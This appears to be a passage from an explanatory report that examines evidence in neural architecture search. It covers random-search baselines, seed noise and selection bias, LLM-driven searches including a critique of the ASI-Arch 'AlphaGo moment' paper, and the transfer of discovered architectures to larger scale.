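The papers that introduced these low-compute methods compared them with weak random baselines. The DARTS paper used 24 random designs on CIFAR-10, and the paper on ENAS, another weight-sharing search, used one. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search the same search space as DARTS and about the same budget.

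They tested two versions of random search. In one, the program starts training many random designs, keeps the best quarter after a short time, trains those four times as long, and so on. This early stopping let it try more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. In the other, the program trains one shared set of weights, switching between random designs as it goes, and then uses those weights to rank thousands of random designs. The table gives average errors on CIFAR-10, with the spread between training runs of the final design. AmoebaNet used a different search space.

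| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | 3,150 | 2.55 ± 0.05 |
| DARTS, as published | 5 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |
| Random baseline of the DARTS team | 4 | 3.29 ± 0.15 |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |

DARTS's published lead was 0.53 points over random choice, 0.25 over random search with early stopping, and 0.07 over random search with shared weights. The last gap is probably too small. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their shared-weights search five more times, the six runs averaged 2.92%, which would restore half of DARTS's lead over early stopping. They had also adjusted this search's settings over several rounds before the run in the table.

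On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 for DARTS (lower is better). A second run of random search with new seeds reached only 56.5, so a comparison based on one run of each method could have put either first.

Li and Talwalkar also checked twelve papers that introduced new search methods at three leading conferences in 2018 and 2019. None supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, and where code was available, the random seeds were missing. The seeds matter because they can change the result. In four trials of DARTS that differed only in their seeds, the final designs had error rates from 2.77% to 3.05%. The design that ranked first of the four after 100 epochs of training ranked last after 600.

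Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues tested the search phase separately, comparing it with random baselines averaged over several seeds. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that their random search found better recurrent cells than any of the specialised methods. Yu and Sciuto's team concluded that experts had designed the search spaces of DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, so well that almost any design drawn from them performs well.

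### What the search space and the training contribute

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much each part contributes. They took eight search methods and five image collections. For each pair they trained eight designs found by the method and eight drawn at random from its search space, using the same training procedure for both. They then computed the relative improvement,

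RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs.

In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched designs did worse than the random ones. Only one method, PDARTS, beat them on all five collections, by 0.2% to 1.2%. This is an easier test than Li and Talwalkar's because it compares a search with the average random design instead of the best of many.

The training procedure affected accuracy far more than the search did. Yang and colleagues took random designs from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 in ten ways, from a plain procedure to one with every common trick, such as hiding parts of the photographs, adding more filters and training for 1,500 epochs. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the plainest and the fullest procedure, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full procedure,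 the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their average accuracy was 97.03%, with a low of 96.18% and a high of 97.56%. Picking the best of the 214 would therefore have gained only about half a percentage point over an average pick. People had already decided how to stack the cells, how many to use and which operations to offer, and those choices left little room for bad designs. When they replaced the operations with a deliberately poor set, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points.

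Random search does so well in a space like this because good designs are common enough to find by chance. If any design in the top 5% will do, each random draw has a 5% chance of finding one, and 60 draws have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one. These odds depend on how rare good designs are, not on the size of the space. If only one design in a million were good, 12,800 random draws would find one about 1% of the time, and a strategy that learned from its failures would have a real advantage.

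### Where search did win

DARTS still beat random search with early stopping in Li and Talwalkar's tests. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey of those methods, concludes from earlier comparisons that random search can find any good design given enough compute, but needs more than evolutionary or weight-sharing search does. Li and Talwalkar propose measuring this difference directly, as how many times more compute random search needs to reach the same score.

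*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) describes a search for networks that label every pixel of an image. Twenty designs from its trained controller scored reliably higher than twenty random ones after both short and longer training, so the controller had clearly learned to propose better designs. But it learned from all the networks trained during the search, and no comparable amount of training went into finding the random designs.

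The importance of training tricks may also be partly specific to small image datasets. *NASTransfer* (2020) confirmed that they have a large effect on CIFAR-10, but found that the effect was negligible on ImageNet, which is much larger. On ImageNet, the search strategy and the choice of smaller dataset for the search made more difference.

Search also found compact networks. AmoebaNet, with 2.8 million parameters, had an error of 2.55%, matching Shake-Shake, a strong hand-designed network with 26 million. The search space accounts for some of the reduction in size, since random search with early stopping produced a network with 2.2 million parameters and an error of 3.03%.

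### The best of many

A search reports the highest score among many designs, and the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose a team tests 100 designs that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%. Each score is 70 plus noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points. Let Φ(z) be the chance that one score lies below 70 + zσ. The chance that all n scores lie below that line is

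Φ(z)^n.

For n = 100 this equals one half when Φ(z) = 0.9931, which gives z = 2.46. So in half of all such searches, the top score is more than 1.23 points too high. The average excess is slightly larger, 2.51σ or about 1.25 points, so the team would typically report a "discovery" at 71.25%.

| Equally good designs tested | Average excess of the top score, in σ | In points, with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
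| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

Retraining the winner with new seeds and ignoring the score that selected it removes the selection bias. The new runs average 70%, because the luck that made this design the winner does not carry over. The average of five new runs has a standard error of 0.5/√5, or 0.22 points, which is small enough to show that a gain of 1.25 points was illusory. A random search with the same number of trials benefits from about as much luck, so comparing the two searches' winners removes most of the bias, while comparing a search's winner with a baseline trained once removes none.

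Real designs differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead usually reflects a better design. If the designs' true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the fraction of the lead that remains on a retest averages τ² / (τ² + σ²). Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs twice each, with different seeds, and the two accuracies differed by 0.13 points on average, which implies a σ of about 0.12. The standard deviation across their 214 designs was 0.23, so seed noise made up about a quarter of the variance. The best of the 214 scored 0.53 points above the average and would probably keep about 0.40 of those points on a retest. Even so, changing the seed reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs among the 32 designs.

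Small language models are noisier. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) studied Canon layers, small additions to a network that blend each token's internal representation with those of its neighbors. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, a typical scale for university research. Architectures differed in accuracy by 1 to 2%, while changing the seed could move the result by 2 to 4%.

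Suppose seed noise has a standard deviation of one point and one design is truly better by one point. With k runs of each design, the standard error of the difference is √(2/k), so each design needs eight runs before the true gap is twice the standard error. Few teams can do sixteen such runs for one comparison. Xu and colleagues' 0.97-point lead over DeltaNet is about the size of this gap, though averaging over fourteen tests cancels some of the noise.

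Allen-Zhu responded by training small models on artificial tasks that isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links for a given number of steps. Canon layers let models follow two to four times as many steps, a far larger gain than variation between random seeds could explain. Some of the same differences then appeared in training on ordinary text, where results are noisy.

### Searches led by language models

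By 2026 several other searches, like Xu and colleagues', used language models to propose designs. These searches don't choose from a fixed set of options, so it is harder to define a random search that has the same options. Of four well-known examples, only AgentNAS was compared with a random search given the same options and budget, and only for the last stage of its search. Apart from one weak outside test of Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, the results come from the systems' own developers, so they lack the independent support that Li and Talwalkar's rerun gave DARTS.

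*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, which separates the two jobs. A language model first proposes up to 160 complete networks, learning from their scores. It then divides the best one into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. An ordinary evolutionary search then tries up to 160 combinations of modules.

Within those slots, random search did as well as evolution, each winning on three of six tasks. The choice of space mattered far more than the search method. On a task with tiled photographs, 160 random draws from AgentNAS's space gave an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 random draws from einspace, a much broader space built from basic operations, gave 69.1%. Better training settings explain only a small part of this gap. On the same task, letting the language model change only the settings of its first design cut the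 error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while letting it change the architecture as well cut the error to 11.2%. Yang and colleagues found the reverse in the narrow DARTS space, where training settings mattered more than architecture. These results suggest that AgentNAS does well because the language model can write a good space.

AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, but those comparisons used one run per task, and the rival scores came from papers that used different training procedures. Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with ten seeds each. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the single run had an error of 38.7%, against 48.2% for the best earlier method. The ten runs averaged 45.2%, which reduced the lead by two thirds. The final evolutionary stage improved significantly on the language model's own best design in three of the six tasks, but made the average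 slightly worse in the other three.

Karpathy's autoresearch is a simpler loop in which a language model edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes on one graphics processor and keeps the edit only if the score improves. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, so the model proposing the edits also learns from the results. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The starting code scored 2.847. After one night, with 88 to 101 experiments per method, random search had reached 2.791, the loop without reinforcement learning 2.734 and the loop with it 2.681.

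Random search was at a disadvantage because it could only pick from a preset grid of settings, while the language models could rewrite the code. It still achieved half the gain of the plain loop. Jain and colleagues report running each method for one night, with no repeats. There are other reasons to be cautious about their paper. It lists "Claude AI" of "Deepmind" as an author, although Claude is a model made by Anthropic. Jain and colleagues also claim to have fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has not released. Their formula for the time saved by stopping bad runs early gives a speed-up of 1.5 with the stated inputs, not the reported 1.35.

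In the largest of the four studies, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026), two language models ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days, testing designs for a system that detects collisions in dashcam videos. Each design combined one of six pretrained video or image models with other components and training settings. After 50 experiments, the language models' best design had an average precision (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.985, against 0.965 for random designs from the same space. After 100, the gap had halved to 0.010. The random search had only 172 runs in total.

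The two counts of 50 began with different amounts of prior information. A data leak had contaminated the scores of 8,730 experiments, so Li began counting after the last of several bug fixes. By then the language models had been given the results of thousands of earlier experiments, while the random search started with none. The validation set held only about 150 videos, so the best score could easily be due to luck. The study's list of top designs also ends at 0.9245, well below every figure in the comparison, so the list and the comparison must use different measurements.

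Most of the improvement came from one choice, a pretrained video model called V-JEPA 2, which all 100 of the best designs used. The language models worked with models made for still images for the first ten days before proposing it. If it had been among the six options from the start, random search would have picked it after about six tries. The best designs from the random search also used it.

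## Examining the paper that claimed an "AlphaGo moment"

Xu and colleagues call their search ASI-Arch. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The search follows the same cycle as Zoph and Le's, but language models propose the designs, write the code and interpret the results. The two published versions of the paper differ on how many designs the team tested, how large the final models were and how much the best design gained.

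### How the search works

ASI-Arch starts from DeltaNet and keeps a pool of the 50 best designs it has found so far. It also has a knowledge base. The team chose about 100 papers on linear attention, and a language model condensed them into about 150 entries, each describing a problem, a method that addresses it and the research it came from. Every experiment then goes through four steps:

1. The program picks a parent design from the top 10 of the pool and four more designs from places 11 to 50. A language model in the role of "Researcher" reads summaries of all five, together with three entries from the knowledge base, and writes a rationale and the code for a new design.
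2. Automatic checks compare the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones, to catch near copies, and look for errors in the code. One serious error is a leak, which lets the network see the tokens it is supposed to predict.
3. The "Engineer", the part of the program that runs experiments, trains a small model with the new design. If the code crashes, a language model reads the error log and repairs it. The Engineer stops a run if training is less than half as fast as with DeltaNet, or if the loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) is suspiciously low.
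4. A language model in the role of "Analyzer" compares the results with those of the parent and other close relatives and writes a note on what seems to have helped or hurt. The program uses the weaknesses listed in the note to look up entries in the knowledge base for later experiments.

The pool stays fixed for the first 200 experiments, which encourages variety. After that, the program updates it once for every 50 new designs.

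The program ranks designs by a score called fitness:

Fitness = ⅓ × [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J].

The two Δ terms are the design's improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in average test score. J is a score between 0 and 1 that another language model gives the design based on its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. In the first version of the paper, the team set the judge's scale by giving DeltaNet 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a refinement by human researchers, 10 out of 10.

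The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and as the improvement in loss grows, each further improvement adds less to the fitness. When the improvement grows from 0 to 1, on whatever scale the program uses, σ rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and adds 0.077 to the fitness. Growth from 2 to 3 raises σ only from 0.88 to 0.95 and adds 0.024. A rise of 0.1 in the review score J adds 0.033. Once a design is well ahead of DeltaNet, a slightly better review therefore raises the fitness more than another large improvement in loss.

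Xu and colleagues wanted this effect because it stops any single measurement from dominating the search. It also gives the judge more influence in the later stages, after about 900 experiments. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post that the forum LessWrong marked as too weak for AI-assisted writing, fairly objects that an eloquent rationale could raise a design's score without improving the design. The judge helps decide which designs become parents and which advance, but it has no effect on the final accuracy tests.

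The team tested the designs in stages to save compute. It ran all 1,773 experiments at the smallest size, 20 million parameters, with 500 questions per benchmark. This took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six per experiment. Of these designs, 1,350 did better than DeltaNet. The team then trained some of them again at 340 million parameters, kept those that beat the existing designs, and chose five finalists for longer training.

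### Two versions of the results

In the original abstract, Xu and colleagues presented ASI-Arch as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. They compared its designs to move 37 and claimed the first "scaling law for scientific discovery", meaning that more compute predictably yields more breakthroughs. The current version makes none of these three claims. It cites papers from 2026, so it appeared at least five months after the original.

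| | July 2025 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Designs trained at 340M parameters | about 400 | about 150 |
| Winning designs | 106 | 105 |
| Share of those trained that won | 27% | 70% |
| Size of the models in the final test | 340M | 1.3B |
| Accuracy tests in the final average | 8 | 14 |
| Best design's lead over DeltaNet | 1.97 points | 0.97 points |
| Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet | 1.30 points | 0.34 points |

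Mamba2 is an efficient architecture designed by people, and both versions use it as the strongest human competitor.

The loss of one winner hardly matters, but the number of designs trained at 340M matters a lot. If the new designs were as good as the baseline and only chance decided which ones scored higher, about half would win. With 400 designs, that would be about 200, so 106 winners would suggest that the typical candidate was worse than the baseline. With 150 designs, it would be about 75, with a standard deviation of six, so 105 winners would be far more than luck in the candidates' own runs could explain. Even then, one unlucky training run of the baseline would make it easier for all 150 designs to win.

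The original list of winners also includes at least one design that should not be there. Only designs that beat DeltaNet on both loss and test score were supposed to advance from the 20M stage. At that size, SpectralContextMixer had a loss of 5.15, against 4.57 for DeltaNet, and a slightly lower test score.

Accounts of the final test also conflict. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor to ASI-Arch, reports the same scores as the current ASI-Arch paper for models with 1.3 billion parameters. But it gives the training data as 100 billion tokens, while the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion, so one of the figures must be wrong. The nearly sevenfold difference changes how much the test shows about longer training.

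### What a straight line of discoveries shows

The "scaling law" rested on a chart plotting the number of winners found so far against the number of experiments, where the points lie close to a straight line. Xu and colleagues keep the chart in the current version and conclude from it that more compute reliably produces more discoveries.

A search that learned nothing would produce the same line. If every experiment has the same chance p of producing a design that clears a fixed bar, the expected number of winners after n experiments is

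p × n,

which is a straight line with slope p. Here p is 105 / 1,773, or 5.9%, about one winner in 17 experiments. The standard deviation of the total is √(n × p × (1 − p)), or about 10. Halfway through, the count would typically be within about five winners of a line drawn from the first experiment to the last. On a chart that goes up to 105, this would look straight.

The line is nearly straight, which suggests that ASI-Arch's success rate stayed nearly constant. If ASI-Arch had become better at finding winners, the line would have curved upward. For example, if the success rate had doubled halfway through, the first half of the experiments would have produced 35 winners and the second half 70. However, the count also depends on which designs the team chose to train at 340M.

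The chart also doesn't show how far each design clears the bar. A design that beats it by a tenth of a point adds one to the count, just as one that beats it by five points does. To see whether the improvements grow, you have to plot the best score so far. The table shows what both curves would look like for a search with no learning, in which every design's score comes from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ.

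| Experiments | Expected winners | Expected best score so far, above the average design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.51σ |
| 200 | 12 | 2.75σ |
| 500 | 30 | 3.04σ |
| 1,000 | 59 | 3.24σ |
| 1,773 | 105 | 3.40σ |

Between experiments 1,000 and 1,773, the number of winners grows by 77%, while the best score rises by only 0.16σ. The best score flattens because each new record makes the next one harder to reach. A search that learns should improve faster than this. Plotting its best score against that of a random search with the same budget would show whether it does.

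The team reports that the average loss and test scores of the 50 best designs kept improving throughout the run. However, the average of the top 50 also improves in a search without learning, because there are more designs to choose from. The team also found that about 78% of the winners from after the first 900 experiments had parents from those first 900, which fits a constant success rate quite well. Most late winners were therefore new variations on early designs, not the end of a long chain of successive improvements.

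Jeong and colleagues found that on several tasks their language model stopped finding better networks, while switching to an ordinary search over the networks' modules brought further gains. A count of designs above a fixed bar could have kept rising during this stall and so hidden it.

### One test supplies half the gain

For the final test in the first version, Xu and colleagues trained the five finalists at 340M parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best, PathGateFusionNet, averaged 48.51% over eight accuracy tests, against 46.54% for DeltaNet. More than half of this 1.97-point lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. DeltaNet scored 52.23% on it, barely better than a coin flip, and PathGateFusionNet scored 60.58%. The difference is 8.35 points, and in an average of eight tests it contributes

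8.35 / 8 = 1.04 points.

The other seven tests together contribute 0.93.

DeltaNet's poor result on BoolQ makes every other model look better by comparison. Gated DeltaNet beat it by 0.78 points on average across all eight tests, but was slightly behind on the other seven. At 1.3 billion parameters, the order on BoolQ reversed. DeltaNet scored 60.58%, while Gated DeltaNet scored 53.98%, down from 60.12% at the smaller size. BoolQ is a poor guide to which architecture is better if a model nearly four times as large can score six points lower than its smaller counterpart.

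The next table gives each model's average lead over DeltaNet, in percentage points, on the same eight tests at both sizes.

| Model | 340M, all eight | 340M, without BoolQ | 1.3B, all eight | 1.3B, without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.78 | −0.22 | −0.67 | +0.17 |
| Mamba2 | +1.30 | +0.49 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +1.97 | +1.07 | +0.86 | +0.71 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.75 | +1.00 | +1.52 | +1.52 |
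| Average of the five finalists | +1.77 | +0.95 | +0.77 | +0.78 |

With BoolQ included, the finalists' average lead seems to shrink by more than half as the models grow, from 1.77 to 0.77 points. Without it, the lead falls from 0.95 to 0.78, so most of the apparent decline comes from one test. Dropping BoolQ after seeing the scores is to some extent choosing the data, and the columns without it are no more official than the others. But they show that the ranking depends heavily on BoolQ, since without it only one of the five finalists, FusionGatedFIRNet, scores higher than Mamba2 at the larger size.

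FusionGatedFIRNet is also the best design over all 14 tests in the current version, averaging 52.01%, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2. Xu and colleagues describe its 0.97-point lead over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's 0.34. In the first version the same ratio was only 1.5. It rose because Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet shrank. This makes the result look stronger at the larger size, although the best design's lead over Mamba2 hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.63 points. The ratio also compares the best of five finalists with a single human design. On average, the five beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points, 1.6 times Mamba2's lead, and one of them did worse than Mamba2.

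The best evidence that the designs improve on DeltaNet is their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word (lower is better). Perplexity depends on every word in a long text rather than a limited number of right or wrong answers, so luck on individual questions affects it less. On Wikipedia text, all five finalists had lower perplexity than all three human designs at both model sizes, which is unlikely to be due to chance. At 1.3B parameters, FusionGatedFIRNet reached 15.77, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet.

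Extra parameters might produce it, though. In the first version, the team reported that most of the generated designs had between 400 and 600 million parameters, apparently counted at the size where DeltaNet has 340 million. They removed designs with excessive parameter counts before the second stage, which limited the difference but didn't eliminate it.

In the current version of the paper, the team also reports that the finalists train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and use more memory. In the time a finalist takes to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on at least 17.7 to 19.8 billion. The published comparison trains every design on the same amount of text, so it does not account for the extra time. Some of the slowness may come from the code rather than the architecture, since the team did not write specialised low-level routines for its designs. The search also does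 little to prevent slow designs, because the Engineer accepts those up to twice as slow as DeltaNet and only the language-model judge discourages them.

### Where the ideas came from

All five finalists add parallel paths around DeltaNet's memory. One path might handle the last few tokens, another a longer stretch of text, and a third might copy the input unchanged. A small network called a gate, or router, sets how much of each path to use for each token.

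The finalists differ mainly in how the gate works. A standard gate divides a fixed total among the paths, so if one of two paths rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the other must fall to 0.2. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path an independent gate with a value between 0 and 1, so it can use both at 0.8. PathGateFusionNet first divides the total between copying and context, then divides the context's share among short-range, long-range and DeltaNet paths. Researchers were already familiar with gates, short-range filters and parallel paths before ASI-Arch combined them in these ways.

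Xu and colleagues also tried to measure how original the designs were. They used a language model to attribute each component of every design to the knowledge base of human papers, the program's notes on its own experiments, or original invention.

| Source of the ideas | All 1,773 designs | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original invention | 10.1% | 6.6% |

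The first version counts about 5,000 components across all the designs, or nearly three per design. If the winners had a similar number each, 6.6% comes to about 20 original ideas among more than 100 winning designs. Original ideas were less common among the winners than among the designs as a whole, so they tended to do worse in this search. Xu and colleagues also observed that the winners' components came from a small set of proven techniques, while the other designs used more exotic ones.

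ASI-Arch did best when it stayed near the human literature and its own earlier results. That is nearly the opposite of AlphaGo's move 37, which was strong despite being so unlike human play. The LessWrong post also describes the winning architectures as heaps of gates and routers that are effective but lack the simplicity of AlphaGo's move.

The 6.6% is a rough figure, because it depends on one language model's guess about where another's ideas came from. There is also no comparable figure for human papers. Most human papers in this field recombine known parts too, and the same classifier might find little original invention in Mamba2. A new combination of old ideas can still be a discovery, but the team's own measurement does not support the claim that the search found principles human researchers could not see.

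### Objections and the team's replies

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* immediately drew criticism for its language. On Hacker News, one commenter argued that if the work matched AlphaGo, other people would have made the comparison. Another thought the abstract read like headlines written in advance for journalists. Jimmc414, who started the discussion, was more hopeful and thought the paper could be very important if others reproduced its results.

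Some readers suspected that the winners were simply lucky, which is reasonable because the final tables show one score per model and no spread between seeds. In Allen-Zhu's experiments with models of the same size, changing the seed could move accuracy by more than the 0.97-point lead. The perplexity results make pure luck an unlikely explanation for the finalists as a group, but they do not show that FusionGatedFIRNet is better than the other four or that its lead in accuracy would survive a second run. FusionGatedFIRNet ranked third of the five at 340M, and PathGateFusionNet, which ranked first at that size, fell to fourth in the 14-test average at 1.3B.

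A more specific objection in Jimmc414's thread was that ASI-Arch scores its designs on the same tests that guide the search, so over thousands of rounds it might tailor them to those tests. In the current version of the paper, Xu and colleagues answer this with results on six benchmarks not used in the search. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests used during the search and by 0.29 on the other six. FusionGatedFIRNet's lead falls from 1.52 points to 0.25.

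Overfitting would produce such a drop, but it may not be the only cause. Mamba2's lead also disappears on the new tests, falling from 0.71 points to −0.13, and nobody used ASI-Arch's scores to design Mamba2. The new tests may just be less sensitive to differences between these models. Scores on one of them, QA4MRE, move in steps of 0.83 points, which implies it has only 120 questions. Two more correct answers on it would raise a model's six-test average by 0.28 points, about as much as the finalists' entire gain. On the other five tests alone, the gain would be 0.61 points. The held-out results therefore slightly favor the new designs, but there are too few questions to estimate by how much.

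Another commenter asked whether the designs that do best in small models also do best in large ones. The first version's list of winners gives some evidence. HyenaMAFR scored 40.69% at 20M parameters, about four points above Gated DeltaNet, and 43.38% at 340M. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter scored only 37.03% at 20M but 44.58% at 340M. Eleven winners that scored above 39.1% at the small size averaged 43.5% at the larger one, and so did fourteen winners that scored below 36.7%. Among the winners, scores at 20M had almost no relationship to scores at 340M. The relationship may be stronger among all the designs, since this list leaves out those that did badly at 340M.

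Such a weak relationship is not surprising, because the test scores at 20M were very noisy. Each score averages seven tests of 500 questions each, or 3,500 questions. At an accuracy of about 37%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. Gated DeltaNet led DeltaNet by 0.37 points at this size, or 13 questions. All the designs presumably faced the same questions, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than the standard error suggests, but differences between seeds add more noise. Loss is less noisy at this scale, and it makes up a third of the fitness score.

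Xu and colleagues also ran the whole search twice more, with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 120 results per run. The best scores were 2.52 and 2.43, on a different scale from the fitness formula, which has a maximum of 1. The areas under the two best-score-so-far curves differed by only 0.45%. This is the right kind of curve to examine, and the close match suggests that the program's progress does not depend on one lucky run. But two runs of a random search would also give similar rising curves, so the reruns don't test how much the search learns.

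The transfer experiments are more informative about the designs. The team applied ideas from the winners to three other families of efficient models, Mamba2, GLA and HGRN2, and reports consistent gains in all three. A design that won by luck in one DeltaNet experiment should not keep helping in other families. If the transferred parts add parameters or slow training, though, the gains have the same drawbacks as before.

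Finally, the team compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source program in which a language model also improves code over many rounds. This kind of comparison can show which program searches better, but not whether the winning designs are a breakthrough. For example, Xu and colleagues had ASI-Evolve fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length one so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ASI-Evolve reached 2.6360 after 17 rounds, while OpenEvolve's published best was 2.6343 after 460. The two used different language models, but ASI-Evolve also did better when both used the same one. Although ASI-Evolve needed far fewer rounds, its score was less than 0.1% higher, because the best known answers are all nearly equal.

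### Which kind of "AlphaGo moment"

The result is a much smaller jump in performance than AlphaGo's. AlphaGo's rating implies that, even on one machine, it would win more than 99% of its games against Crazy Stone, its best competitor. FusionGatedFIRNet beats Mamba2, the best human design in the comparison, on eight of 14 tests, by 0.63 points on average, before any adjustment for its slower training. We also can't tell how many years of progress this gain represents. Xu and colleagues compare their designs with only three human ones, all from 2024, and Gated DeltaNet has the lowest average of the three at 1.3B parameters even though it builds on DeltaNet, so the scores don't provide a yearly rate of progress.

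ASI-Arch has a better case as a discovery, though mainly for its method. The program ran 1,773 experiments, repaired its own code and found designs that predict text better than a good human baseline, which is a real engineering achievement. It used about 20,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Zoph and Le's search needed, although the processors were much newer. But the designs are careful recombinations of known parts, and no expert had predicted that such combinations would fail. One commenter in Jimmc414's thread was surprised only that nobody had seriously tried it sooner, since every experiment runs on a computer.

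The paper owed much of its public attention to its title. Its Hacker News discussion had only 29 points after 18 hours, far less attention than AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol drew. The public could also understand Lee's defeat without reading DeepMind's paper. ASI-Arch had no comparable contest, so readers who wanted to know what it had achieved had to work through tables of benchmark scores, in which a single yes-or-no test could account for half the gain.

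## Testing whether discovered architectures hold up at larger scale

Xu and colleagues ran their search on models with 20 million parameters, while the largest language models have thousands of times as many. A new design that beats the baseline at small scale is useful to a developer only if it still does so at that larger scale. To test this, researchers have to train both designs at several sizes and measure how the performance gap changes.

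### Matching compute and fitting curves

A good version of this test has four steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets, each many times larger than the last.
2. At each budget, train every design on as much text as its cost allows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens, so a design that needs 10% more arithmetic per token trains on about 9% less text.
3. Fit a curve to each design's losses. Over a wide range, loss falls roughly as a power of compute, L = a × C^(−k), which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The constant a sets the height of the line and k its steepness.
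4. Work out how many times as much compute the baseline needs to match the new design.

If the baseline has constants a₀ and k₀ and the new design has a₁ and k₁, this last number, the savings factor, is

s = (a₀ / a₁)^(1/k₀) × C^(k₁/k₀ − 1),

where C is the compute spent on the new design. If the two lines are equally steep, the second part equals 1 and the savings factor is the same at every size. A steeper line for the new design makes it grow with compute. A flatter one makes it shrink until the lines cross and the baseline wins.

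The table shows two invented curves that cross. The baseline follows 4.00 × C^(−0.05) and the new design follows 3.82 × C^(−0.04), where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest budget.

| Compute | Baseline loss | New design's loss | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 3.820 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.565 | 3.484 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.177 | 3.177 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.832 | 2.898 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 2.524 | 2.643 | 0.40 |

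A team that stopped at a budget of 10 would report that the design saves more than a third of the compute. At 10,000, the same design needs two and a half times as much compute as the baseline. The savings shrink between the first two budgets, which suggests that the design may lose its advantage at larger scale. But a straight line can be drawn through any two points, so checking whether the trend is linear takes measurements from at least three budgets.

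### Few changes to the Transformer transfer

Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, the attention-based architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Researchers have since proposed many improvements, but few have been widely adopted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of them in one Google codebase. They trained each modified model on about 34 billion tokens and compared it with a baseline Transformer of 223 million parameters, usually keeping either the parameter count or the amount of computation close to the baseline's.

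Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Many of those that helped were small, such as a new activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to each number between its larger operations. Others added parameters, slowed training, or had been developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, none of which matched the baseline, but didn't tune the others as thoroughly.

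Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the baseline with three seeds and found that its average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across seeds. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. With 19 comparisons, a conventional 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 62% of the time (1 − 0.95^19). Only two changes, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down early with all three seeds.

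Seven promising changes trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team had only one baseline run at that size, so an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look good. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth and a combination rising from seventh to first. Small models seem more useful for identifying bad changes than for ranking good ones, which is consistent with the weak relationship between ASI-Arch's scores at 20 million and 340 million parameters.

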